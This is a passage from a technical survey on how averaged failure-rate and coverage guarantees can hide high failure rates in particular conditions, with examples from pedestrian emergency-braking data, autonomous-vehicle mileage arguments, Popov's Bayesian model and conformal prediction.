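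The benefit varied widely between their two examples. For a car braking behind another, the failures lay in a thin strip at the edge of the starting region. With N samples, the gap between the bound and the true failure rate (about 0.85%) shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for ordinary sampling. The benefit was smaller for a quadcopter, partly because the learned region missed some failures. A million samples gave a bound of 1.38% instead of 1.43%, when the true rate was about 1.37%. Liu and Feng note that importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex traffic, where the weights vary enormously.

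The method doesn't reduce the number of runs needed for a failure-free test. With α = 50% and no failures, the bound of Dietrich and colleagues needs 1,723 runs to reach 1% at 95% confidence, whereas the ordinary test needs 299. The method is useful when failures do occur and the team wants a precise figure for V.

That figure is still an average. In the delivery example, 1,000 draws would include about 505 icy deliveries, which the team could use without weights to calculate a separate certificate for ice. The weights are unnecessary because the extra icy deliveries vary in slope, load and temperature just as icy deliveries in the mixture do. If the team drew mostly steep icy driveways, it would have to reweight the samples within the ice stratum to bound v for ice.

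Rare-event simulation can reduce the number of runs needed within a single stratum. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) explains that the number of ordinary runs needed to estimate a small failure probability p grows as 1/p, and splits the failure into a series of less rare steps. The method copies the simulated runs that reach one step and continues the copies from there. For example, a slip on ice might lead to a loss of balance and then a fall. If each of these three steps has a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, the failure rate is 0.1%, and the team can estimate each 10% from a few hundred runs. The simulator must be able to save and restart a run, and its physics must be accurate close to the fall. Copies with a shared past aren't independent, so the team can't use the binomial formula to turn the resulting estimate into a certificate.

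## Road records sorted by condition

Testers can't control the light or the weather on public roads, so an analyst has to sort crashes by condition after they happen. The sorting is fairly easy because police reports usually include the light and the road surface. But the reports don't cover trips that ended safely, so the analyst may know how many crashes happened in the dark without knowing how many miles people drove in the dark. Those miles are needed to calculate either w_k or v_k.

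### Pedestrian braking on unlit roads

Pedestrian emergency braking warns a driver who is about to hit someone and applies the brakes if necessary. The best-known evidence on how it performs in different light comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compared otherwise identical cars with and without the system, which was an optional extra on the models studied. It compared the two groups' pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year. Because the miles each group drove were unknown, it also compared each group's pedestrian crashes with its crashes of a type that the system can't influence, using those as a substitute for mileage.

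According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), the study covered nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes of cars from model years 2017 to 2020. Cars with the system had a 27% lower pedestrian crash rate. For nearly 650 of the crashes, Cicchino also had details of the light, the speed limit and the car's movement:

| Condition | Reduction in pedestrian crashes |
|---|---|
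| Daylight | 32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial light | 33% |
| Night, no street lighting | None |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% |
| Speed limit of 30–35 mph | 34% |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | None |
| Car turning | None |

More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). If the system prevented 32% of fatal crashes everywhere else and none on those roads, it would prevent at most about 21% of fatal crashes overall. Every crash has equal weight in the 27% average, so a buyer who cares mainly about deaths needs an average with different weights.

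The study found that cars with the system hit pedestrians on unlit roads about as often as cars without it. This comparison doesn't give a violation rate, which could be high or low, because the study doesn't report crashes per mile. The study's 650 crashes, only some of them on unlit roads, are also too few to rule out a small benefit in the dark.

### Newer crash records

The average benefit looks smaller in newer data. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* found that cars with pedestrian braking had 9% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. MITRE runs the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the US road safety regulator pool their data.

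A follow-up, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), sorts 7,447 such crashes with at least a possible injury by condition. It gives the percentage of cars that had pedestrian braking, both in these crashes and in a control group of cars hit from behind, a crash that the struck car's brakes can't prevent. These percentages allow a rough version of Cicchino's second method. On unlit roads at night, cars with the system had about 180 pedestrian crashes and 5,560 control crashes, or 3.2 pedestrian crashes per hundred control crashes. Cars without it had about 624 and 13,680, or 4.6 per hundred. The first rate is 0.71 times the second.

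| Light | Pedestrian crashes | Cars with the system, pedestrian crashes | Cars with the system, control crashes | Relative crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 4,161 | 26.5% | 32.4% | 0.75 |
| Dark, lit road | 2,056 | 23.9% | 32.0% | 0.67 |
| Dawn or dusk | 372 | 24.5% | 30.9% | 0.73 |
| Dark, unlit road | 804 | 22.4% | 28.9% | 0.71 |

If the system prevented a third of crashes in daylight and none on unlit roads, the last figure should be about one and a half times the first. It is slightly lower than the first, so these figures don't show the pattern Cicchino found, but they don't refute it because they aren't adjusted for the age of the car, the driver or the state. Such differences clearly matter, because the same rough method gives an overall reduction of 29%, far more than MITRE's 9%. If the true average reduction is only 9%, a complete loss of it in the dark would be hard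 to detect in 804 crashes. After adjusting for several other factors, PARTS found no statistically significant effect of light (p = 0.167) and estimated that it would have needed about 10,900 crashes to detect one.

There is much more data on ordinary emergency braking, which reacts to the car in front. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) estimates that it prevents 49% of crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. The same rough calculation from the 2026 figures gives relative crash rates of 0.42 on dry roads and 0.46 on wet ones, but 0.75 on snow or slush and 0.78 on ice or frost. So the benefit seems much smaller in winter conditions, possibly because the tyres have less grip or the sensors work less well. Only 1.3% of these crashes happened on snow or ice, so the 49% average would change by less than one percentage point even if the system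 were useless there.

PARTS cautions that its 2026 study doesn't measure effectiveness directly. Snowy regions may have a different proportion of equipped cars than other regions, and nobody knows whether drivers had switched the system off.

### Tests in the dark

Track tests avoid these problems because the tester controls the light. IIHS ran eight small SUVs in full darkness while preparing a night test, and most performed worse than in daylight. The exception was a Volkswagen Taos, which relies on radar alone. It performed the same in both, but it had been the worst of the eight in daylight. Similar results across conditions can therefore mean that a system is equally poor in all of them.

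IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports the first official results of the nighttime test. The test required ambient light below 1 lux, roughly that of a full moon. A dummy either crossed the road or moved along its edge as cars approached at 12 to 37 mph, with separate trials for low and high beams. Of 23 vehicles, 19 had earned one of the top two ratings in daylight, but only 11 did at night, and four earned no credit. The Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy in both scenarios at every speed with both beams.

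IIHS bases each score on five runs, which is enough to expose a system that hardly brakes at all. But a system that avoids a collision in all five runs could still have a failure rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence.

Conditions in the dark also vary widely. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three cars at 40 km/h towards a mannequin crossing the road. They varied its clothing and set the lighting on the crosswalk to 0, 10 or 20 lux. The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. These percentages depend on the experimenters' choice of clothing and lighting, so they aren't estimates of how often the cars would hit people at night.

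The results for reflective strips are the most surprising. The strips were placed on the mannequin's limbs and body to make human movement recognisable, yet neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the mannequin wearing them. A tester who assumed that more visible pedestrians are always easier to detect would have skipped this condition. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be inadequate or the detection software unable to handle the variety of ways people look at night.

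In tests at 25 mph, AAA's *Pedestrian AEB Effectiveness* (2025) found that cars avoided the dummy in 60% of night runs, up from none in AAA's 2019 tests. High-visibility clothing again had mixed effects at night, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds* notes that AAA tested only four sedans, so the 60% is weak evidence about cars in general.

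### The US rule on braking in darkness

In March 2022, IIHS petitioned regulators to require pedestrian braking that works in the dark as well as in daylight. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, later adopted *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which requires new light vehicles to have emergency braking that also responds to pedestrians.

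Large carmakers currently have until September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, with 60 days for public comment. NHTSA explains in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests.

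The standard requires a car to avoid collisions in several test scenarios at increasing speeds, so good braking in daylight doesn't make up for poor braking in the dark. This protects people on unlit roads, but carmakers can't comply until their cars pass the hardest scenario. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and says 90% of new cars already have some form of emergency braking. Since braking in easy conditions is already common, the delay probably matters most in conditions where current systems perform poorly.

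The U.S. House of Representatives' *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from February 2026, would make the requirement explicit by having the rule amended to ensure that braking works in both daylight and low light, at all speeds the rule covers for pedestrian braking.

### Driving to safety

For automated cars, the usual statistic is an accident rate per mile over all conditions. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many miles it would take to establish one. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as a trial that either succeeds or fails, and use the same formula as a zero-failure test:

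N = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

An automated fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

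Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could prove safety this way before releasing the cars. Waymo's fleet has since driven nearly the shorter distance, but the resulting bound would still be an average, so it could hide a high failure rate in rare conditions.

Popov (2025) objects in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* that a single rate treats all miles as equally risky. This objection is slightly too strong, because the formula only requires the test miles to be independent draws from the same mixture as the future ones. Popov also argues that this weaker assumption is hard to justify and even harder to enforce. A company might test mostly on quiet motorways and then sell the cars in snowy cities.

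### Popov's model

Popov's alternative keeps a separate accident rate for each operating condition and treats both the rates and each condition's share of the miles as uncertain. The model is Bayesian, so it starts with a probability distribution describing the assessor's beliefs and updates it as new mileage data arrive.

The belief about each v_k is a Beta(a, b) distribution, which has a mean of a/(a + b). Each mile in condition k adds one to a if it has an accident and one to b if it doesn't. The belief about the shares is a Dirichlet distribution, which works like a tally where each new mile adds one to the count for its condition. In Popov's example, the tally starts with 100 miles, and the five conditions have expected shares of 10%, 10%, 40%, 30% and 10%. In the model, the shares and accident rates are independent, so the mean of V is the sum of each condition's mean share times its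 mean accident rate.

Five cars then drive 100 miles each without an accident:

| Condition | Expected share before | Mean rate before | Miles driven | Expected share after | Mean rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0066 | 127 | 22.8% | 0.0047 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.0025 | 123 | 22.2% | 0.0022 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.0013 | 109 | 24.8% | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.0020 | 76 | 17.7% | 0.0019 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.0025 | 65 | 12.5% | 0.0021 |
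| Whole mixture | | 0.00229 | 500 | | 0.00245 |

The accident rates are unrealistically high, which keeps the example small. (For condition 1, the paper's table prints the updated distribution as Beta(2, 326). The starting distribution was Beta(2, 299), so 127 clean miles should give Beta(2, 426), and the printed mean of 0.0047 fits only the second version.)

The predicted accident rate rose even though there were no accidents. The mean rate fell in every condition, but the expected share of condition 1, the most dangerous, rose from 10% to about 23%. If we update only the shares and leave the five accident rates unchanged, the mean of V rises to 0.00306. Updating the accident rates on the clean record as well lowers the mean to 0.00245, which is still above its original value.

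If we instead hold the shares at their starting values, the mean falls to 0.00195. So the pessimism comes entirely from treating the test miles as evidence of where the cars will drive in future, not from giving each condition its own accident rate.

Popov also considers a version in which one car has two accidents, one in condition 1 and one in condition 2. The table below compares the mean predictions. The figures for a single overall rate are approximate.

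| Model | No accidents | Two accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.00229 | 0.00229 |
| One overall rate | 0.0020 | 0.0025 |
| Five rates, shares held fixed | 0.00195 | 0.00229 |
| Five rates, shares updated | 0.00245 | 0.00322 |

With a single rate, the assessor in effect assumes that the 500 miles were divided in the expected proportions, with only 50 in condition 1. The cars should then have had about 1.1 accidents, so two is more than expected. But the cars drove 127 miles in condition 1, and the starting beliefs imply about 1.6 accidents for that mix of miles. Two is close to 1.6, so the prediction with fixed shares hardly changes. Recording the conditions is therefore useful even if the assessor learns nothing about future shares from the test.

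The paper reports that the single-rate prediction becomes more optimistic even after two accidents, and it gives the same probabilities for two accidents as for none. This must be a mistake, because two accidents are more than that model predicted.

### When test miles are evidence of future use

Updating the shares makes sense if the future miles will come from the same source as the recorded ones. A taxi company that has served the same city for a year can reasonably expect a similar mix of streets and weather next year, and so can a private owner who keeps the same commute. If such a car turns out to spend 23% of its miles in the worst condition, when the assessor had expected 10%, that is evidence that it is less safe than the assessor thought, and a month without accidents may not outweigh it.

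It doesn't make sense if engineers chose the test routes. A careful team sends its cars into difficult conditions on purpose, because that is where it knows least, and the choice has nothing to do with where customers will drive. Suppose all 500 clean miles in Popov's example had been in a single condition:

| Where the cars drove all 500 miles | Mean of V, shares held fixed | Mean of V, shares updated |
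|---|---|---|
| Condition 1, the most dangerous | 0.00188 | 0.00239 |
| Condition 3, the safest | 0.00216 | 0.00119 |

With fixed shares, a clean record in the most dangerous condition lowers the predicted failure rate more than a clean record on easy roads, as it should. If the shares are updated, the same record in the dangerous condition raises the predicted rate above its pre-test value, while 500 clean miles on easy roads nearly halve it. A company whose approval depended on the updated figure would have an incentive to test only on easy roads.

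The size of the effect also depends on how confident the assessor was in the original shares. The starting tally contains only 100 miles, so the 500 new miles outweigh it. If the starting tally had 10,000 miles in the same proportions, the mean of V after the clean test would be 0.00198, close to the result with fixed shares.

Even in ordinary use, the tally probably changes too fast. The model treats each mile as an independent draw from the mixture, but a car in the rain will usually still be in the rain a mile later. Two of the five cars drove 90 of the 127 miles in condition 1, and those miles could easily come from a few long trips. Popov acknowledges that successive miles may not be independent and proposes instead to model how cars move between conditions.

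The uneven driving also suggests that one set of shares may not suit the whole fleet. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, estimates each car's shares from its own driving and the accident rates from the whole fleet. This is sensible because cars with the same software should have similar accident rates in the same conditions, but their owners may live in very different places. In the accident-free example, this method gives a mean of 0.00189 for the first car, which drove only 7 miles in condition 1, and 0.00257 for the fifth, which drove 45. A manufacturer could then warn or recall only the cars whose driving makes them too dangerous.

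Popov also worries that developers who must meet an averaged target will neglect unlikely conditions. With this approach, if the fleet had enough data on a neglected condition, a car that spent much of its time in that condition would have a high predicted rate, even if the fleet's average looked fine.

Popov looked for real data to test the method and found that accident databases in the United States, Britain and Germany weren't detailed enough. Automated cars could supply the missing detail, because a car that has to stay within its operational design domain must keep checking which conditions it is in. Its operator could therefore log the miles driven in each condition along with the accidents.

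## Marginal and conditional coverage in conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that adds error margins to the output of any predictive model. Its basic guarantee holds on average over all cases, much like an averaged violation bound, so it can also hide high failure rates in particular conditions. Statisticians have proved that some stronger guarantees are impossible and have found practical methods for achieving others. Much of this work also applies to controllers.

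### How split conformal prediction works

Suppose the delivery robot has a model that predicts its stopping distance from features such as speed, load and surface. Before it steps onto a cycle path, it needs to know how far off the prediction could be. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook, begin with the simplest version of the method, split conformal prediction:

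1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Apply it to the other part, which contains N calibration cases, and record how far each prediction is from the true value.
3. Choose a permitted miss rate α and sort the N errors from smallest to largest. Take the error at position (1 − α)(N + 1) in the list, rounding the position up if necessary, and call it q.
4. For a new case, return the prediction plus or minus q.

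With α = 20% and nine calibration stops with errors of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 11 and 19 cm, the position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so q is the eighth smallest error, 11 cm. If the model predicts a stopping distance of 60 cm, the interval runs from 49 to 71 cm.

This works because, if the new stop and the nine old ones come from the same source, the new stop's error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten errors. The interval contains the true distance if the new error is among the eight smallest, which has a probability of 80%.

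This argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. A poor model makes large errors on the calibration cases, so its intervals are wide, but they still contain the truth at least 80% of the time. The errors can follow any distribution. The cases only have to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and independent draws from one mixture meet this condition. With too few cases, the only valid interval is infinitely long. For α = 5%, the method needs at least 19 calibration cases, because with 18 it would have to use the 19th smallest error, which doesn't exist.

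Users can replace the absolute error with any other score that measures how badly a value fits the model. The prediction set then contains every value whose score is at most q.

### Coverage on average and coverage in each case

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage: the set contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α on average over all cases. Conditional coverage is the same promise for each case separately. If X stands for the features of the new case, it requires

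P(the set contains the true value | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x.

Group coverage lies in between and makes the promise for each group on some list.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's statements could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, as long as the under-25s make up no more than 5% of patients.

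A less extreme case shows how 95% overall can leave one group with 50%. Suppose 90% of the robot's stops are on dry ground, where the model's error is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 cm. The other 10% are on ice, where it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 cm. With plenty of calibration data, q settles at 20 cm, because an interval of ±20 cm contains the true distance in every stop on dry ground and in half of the stops on ice:

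0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%

The intervals are too narrow on ice and needlessly wide on dry ground, where ±9.5 cm would be enough for 95%.

### Why nobody can guarantee coverage at every point

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that a method can't guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution unless its intervals have infinite expected length. The result applies when features such as speed, load and temperature vary continuously, so that no exact combination of them has a positive probability.

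Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it by taking any exact combination of features x and any stopping distance, even an absurd one such as a kilometre. They then imagine a second world that matches the real one except that one stop in ten million has exactly the features x and a stopping distance of one kilometre. In that world, every stop with features x takes a kilometre, because ordinary stops never match x exactly. A method with 95% conditional coverage must therefore include one kilometre in its interval at x at least 95% of the time.

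But the method can use only its data. A sample of 1,000 stops from the second world has at most a 0.01% chance of containing the strange stop. Without it, the sample looks just like one from the real world, so the interval at x must also include one kilometre at least 94.99% of the time in the real world. Making the strange stop rarer pushes this figure up to 95%. The same argument works for every other distance, so each distance is in the interval with a probability of at least 95%, and the interval's expected length is infinite.

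The theorem covers every distribution with continuous features, so such a method gives long intervals even when the distribution is smooth. The method is no more informative than one that ignores the data and returns all possible values 95% of the time and an empty set the other 5%.

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, derive the same result from statistical theory of the 1950s. They treat a prediction set as the list of values that a test doesn't reject. For each candidate value, the test adds the new case with that value to the data and checks whether the combined data still look exchangeable. Coverage depends on how often the test rejects the true value, and the size of the set depends on how often it fails to reject wrong ones. They show that a test which guarantees conditional coverage for every distribution has no power,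 meaning it rejects wrong values no more often than it is allowed to reject the true one.

Their approach also handles outcomes with a limited range, where the set can't be infinitely long. The set must then take up at least 1 − α of the range on average. If the robot's stopping distance can't exceed 2 metres, a 95% interval must average at least 1.9 metres in length.

Conditional coverage can be achieved by making assumptions about the data. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the textbook prediction interval for linear regression has conditional coverage at every point if the outcome is a linear function of the features plus normal errors with the same spread everywhere. The robot doesn't meet the last condition, because its errors spread four times as far on ice.

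### Coverage in every group of a minimum size

Barber and colleagues also consider a weaker promise, coverage of at least 1 − α in every group with a share of at least δ. Marginal coverage of 1 − αδ is enough to guarantee it, by the same argument that gives the limit v_k ≤ ε/w_k:

αδ ≥ P(miss)
≥ P(miss and the case is in the group)
≥ δ × P(miss | the case is in the group)

For α = 5% and δ = 10%, the method has to use 99.5% intervals instead of 95% ones. At least 199 calibration cases are then needed for a finite interval, instead of 19.

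This seems wasteful, because it widens the intervals everywhere to protect groups that may not need it. But Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it has to protect every group of share δ under every distribution. Imagine a world that consists of a huge but finite list of stops drawn from the real mixture. Each stop on the list has its own exact speed, load and temperature, so some set of feature values picks out precisely the stops that the intervals miss. A small sample from the list looks just like a sample from the real mixture, so the guarantee has to hold in the finite world too. If the misses had a total share of more than αδ, a group of share δ could contain enough of them to have a miss rate above α. The overall miss rate can therefore be no more than αδ, which is what the simple solution already requires. (This sketch leaves out methods that randomise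 their intervals, for which the theorem has a more complicated formula.)

The guarantee requires wider intervals even when narrower ones would already have the right coverage everywhere. If the errors are normal with the same spread everywhere, intervals of ±1.96 standard deviations have 95% coverage at every point, but nobody can know this without making assumptions. According to the theorem's formula, a method that guarantees 95% coverage in every group with a share of at least 10% needs intervals that average at least ±2.81 standard deviations. For groups as small as 1%, the average must be at least ±3.48.

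### A separate threshold for each named group

Mondrian conformal prediction guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α in every group, provided that the groups don't overlap and the user defines them without looking at the calibration data. It calculates a separate q for each group from that group's own calibration errors, so the ranking argument works within each group. The groups can even depend on the outcome, as *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (2026) notes in a study of robot contact.

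With plenty of data, the stopping-distance example gives the following intervals:

| Method | Dry ground | Ice | Coverage on ice | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 95% overall | ±20 cm | ±20 cm | 50% | 20 cm |
| One threshold, 99.5% overall | ±38 cm | ±38 cm | 95% | 38 cm |
| A threshold for each surface | ±9.5 cm | ±38 cm | 95% | 12.35 cm |
| Shortest intervals with 95% overall | ±10 cm | ±20 cm | 50% | 11 cm |

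Separate thresholds give intervals that cover stops on ice as well as the 99.5% intervals do, with about a third of the average width. These intervals are also narrower on average than those from the single 95% threshold, which are wider than necessary on dry ground.

But a designer who cares only about average width would choose the last row, covering all stops on dry ground and only half of those on ice, because an extra centimetre of half-width covers another 10% of stops on dry ground but only 2.5% on ice. The same incentive leads a designer with an averaged violation limit to put all the permitted falls on ice.

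Tibshirani and colleagues show that this is a general feature of the most efficient methods. The method that gives the shortest sets on average, among all those with guaranteed marginal coverage, uses a score equal to one divided by the probability density of the outcome given the features. If the errors are normal but their spread varies, this score makes the intervals shorter where the spread is large. They write that this "sacrifices local coverage but improves efficiency". Dividing each error by its estimated spread gives longer intervals on average but comes closer to conditional coverage if the estimates are accurate.

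*Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) compares several methods on predictions of how much repeated stress steel can withstand. The target was 90%, and the table gives the lowest and highest coverage across four quartiles of the data:

| Method | Lowest coverage | Highest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 75.8% | 97.9% |
| One threshold, scaled by estimated difficulty | 87.2% | 94.0% |
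| A threshold for each quartile | 91.7% | 93.9% |

The scaled method produced intervals 169.5 megapascals wide in the fourth quartile, compared with roughly 65 to 72 in the others, but coverage there still fell short of the target. Only separate thresholds reached 90% coverage in that quartile.

*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) finds a similar pattern in intervals for the evaluation scores of 50 AI agents. Average coverage was 80.4%, close to the 80% target, but it was only 64.6% for the 15 agents with the most volatile scores. A separate threshold for volatile agents raised their average to 80.4% and reduced the number with coverage below 75% from eleven to two. Group coverage is itself an average, so it can still hide low coverage for individual members.

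In robotics, *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) groups a robot's states by how close they are to breaking a safety limit. Perception errors grow as the robots approach the edge of the camera's field of view, so a single threshold would be too small there, where mistakes are most dangerous. The method gives each group its own threshold and α, with a stricter α near the edge. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) learns how to divide a robot's inputs, including its observations, into regions and calibrates predictions of the robot's motion separately in each region.

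Like per-condition certificates, separate thresholds require more data. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) gives a practical requirement of around one hundred labelled cases per group, because a threshold based on fewer errors varies too much from sample to sample. When a group has too few cases, the method merges it with similar groups, and the guarantee then holds only for the merged cluster.

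Like a per-condition certificate, group coverage still holds when a winter makes ice more common, but it may not hold when the ice itself changes. If the ice is colder and smoother than in the calibration data, coverage on ice can fall by up to the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of icy stops, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event.

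### Overlapping regions and VC dimension

Mondrian calibration needs groups that don't overlap, but a stop can be both icy and steep. Barber and colleagues offer a method that works for any family of regions. For each new case, it calculates a threshold for every region that contains the case and enough calibration data, then uses the largest. This guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α in every region of the family that contains at least a fraction δ of cases. The intervals can be wider than necessary because a fairly easy stop gets the threshold of the hardest region it belongs to.

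How useful the intervals are depends on how rich the family is, which is usually measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of points from which the family can pick out every possible subset. Temperature ranges have a VC dimension of 2 because they can pick out any subset of two stops at different temperatures, but with three stops, no range contains the coldest and the warmest without the one in between. The family of all possible regions has an infinite VC dimension, which is why it can always single out the misses.

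Barber and colleagues show that if the VC dimension is at least 2N + 2, a method generally faces the same limits as if it had to guarantee coverage in every region of share δ. They use a slightly stricter version of the dimension and require coverage for all exchangeable data. If the dimension is well below δN/(ln N)², their method gives intervals almost as short as if the region thresholds were calculated from the true distribution.

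For balls in a space of d features, meaning all cases within some distance of a central one, the VC dimension is d + 1. With slope, temperature and load as features, it is 4. For δ = 10% and 10,000 calibration stops, δN/(ln N)² is about 12, which is promising, but the theorem contains unspecified constants, so we can't tell from it whether 10,000 stops are enough. If the features are instead the 100,000 pixel values of a camera image, and a region is any set of images on one side of a linear boundary, the VC dimension is 100,001. With fewer than 50,000 cases, the restriction to these regions then doesn't help.

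### Coverage under a chosen class of shifts

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, express conditional coverage in terms of weights. Give every case a weight f(X) that depends only on its features. Coverage is exactly 1 − α at every point if and only if

E[f(X) × (hit − (1 − α))] = 0 for every f,

where "hit" is 1 if the set contains the true value and 0 otherwise. No useful method can achieve this for every f, but a user can choose a smaller class of weights. A constant weight gives marginal coverage. Weights that are 1 inside a group and 0 outside give group coverage, and these groups may overlap. Weights that rise as the temperature falls give coverage in a colder year, as long as the weather changes only which stops occur and not how the robot behaves in a given stop.

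Their method replaces the single threshold q with a function of the features, fitted by quantile regression so that a share α of the errors lies above its curve. At the best fit, the weighted share of errors above the curve is also α for every weight in the class, apart from small corrections for errors exactly on the curve. The method includes the new case in the fit, with a trial value for its outcome, just as it includes the calibration cases, so the same balance holds for the new case on average.

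For a list of groups, the coverage in each is at least 1 − α and, if the scores have no ties, at most

1 − α + (number of groups)/((N + 1) × share of the group).

With 20 groups and 10,000 calibration cases, coverage in a group that makes up 5% of cases can exceed the target by at most 4 percentage points. For a group that makes up 1%, the limit is 20 points, which is uninformative when the target is 95%. The intervals in a rare group may therefore be much wider than necessary, but they won't be too narrow on average. A randomised version of the method achieves coverage of exactly 1 − α in every group.

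Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on predictions of violent crime rates in American communities, using 650 communities for calibration and a coverage target of 90%. They measured average coverage over all communities, first unweighted and then weighted in turn by the percentage of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian residents. Split conformal prediction met the target only in the unweighted average, while their method met it in all five cases. They also allowed weights centred on any combination of features. The method can't guarantee exact coverage for such a broad class of weights, but it can estimate how far coverage is from the target. These estimates correctly showed that coverage was too low in communities with many older residents and too high in those with high incomes.

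*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends this approach to groups that depend on the outcome as well as the features, including groups that a case belongs to only with some probability. Its error limit for a group is roughly proportional to the square root of (number of groups)/N and inversely proportional to the group's share, so the limit is again loosest for rare groups.

### The parallel with violation bounds

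Conformal prediction matches violation bounds almost term by term:

| Conformal prediction | Violation bound |
|---|---|
| The set misses the true value | The episode ends in a violation |
| Permitted miss rate α | Bound ε |
| Marginal coverage of at least 1 − α | V ≤ ε |
| Miss rate in group k | Failure rate v_k |
| A miss rate of αδ overall allows at most α in a group of share δ | V ≤ ε allows at most ε/w_k in condition k |
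| Mondrian calibration | Per-condition certificates |

Split conformal prediction is a scenario problem with one decision variable, the threshold q. The task is to find the smallest q that is at least as large as every calibration error that remains after the r largest are discarded. Calafiore's limit on the average violation probability, (r + d)/(N + 1), therefore applies with d = 1. In the example with nine stops (N = 9), the method discards only the 19 cm error, so r = 1 and the limit is 2/10, which equals α.

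The impossibility result also applies here. A tester can't rule out that the robot always fails at an exact combination of speed, load and temperature that the test never included. Without further assumptions, an upper bound on the failure rate at every such combination has to be close to 100% almost everywhere.

Poor results in one condition are easier to fix in conformal prediction than in a controller. A statistician can always raise a group's coverage by widening its intervals, and ±40 cm would cover every stop on ice. Mondrian calibration therefore always reaches its target, though some intervals may become too wide to be useful. A gait that falls on 20% of icy deliveries has no equivalent adjustment, so a per-condition test may only show that the controller is bad. The team then has to redesign it or restrict where it operates.

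Wide prediction sets also limit where a robot can go when it acts on them. In *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2026) study a robot that has to keep different distances from different kinds of objects, such as 1 metre from trees and 3 metres from cars. Conformal prediction gives each cell of the robot's map a set of possible labels. If a cell could be a tree or a car, the robot keeps 3 metres away. A higher required success rate makes the sets larger and the robot more cautious. When no safe path remains, the robot explores until the sets shrink. The guaranteed success rate is again an average, here over environments.

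A robot that changes its behaviour in response to the intervals can also invalidate them. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception* assumes that the calibration runs come from the same controller as the later ones. If wider intervals make the delivery robot walk more slowly, its new stops no longer resemble the calibration stops. Sundarsingh and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each calibration environment on the worst mapping error along any path the robot could take, so the guarantee holds whichever path it chooses. In practice, they approximate this worst error using a finite set of paths.

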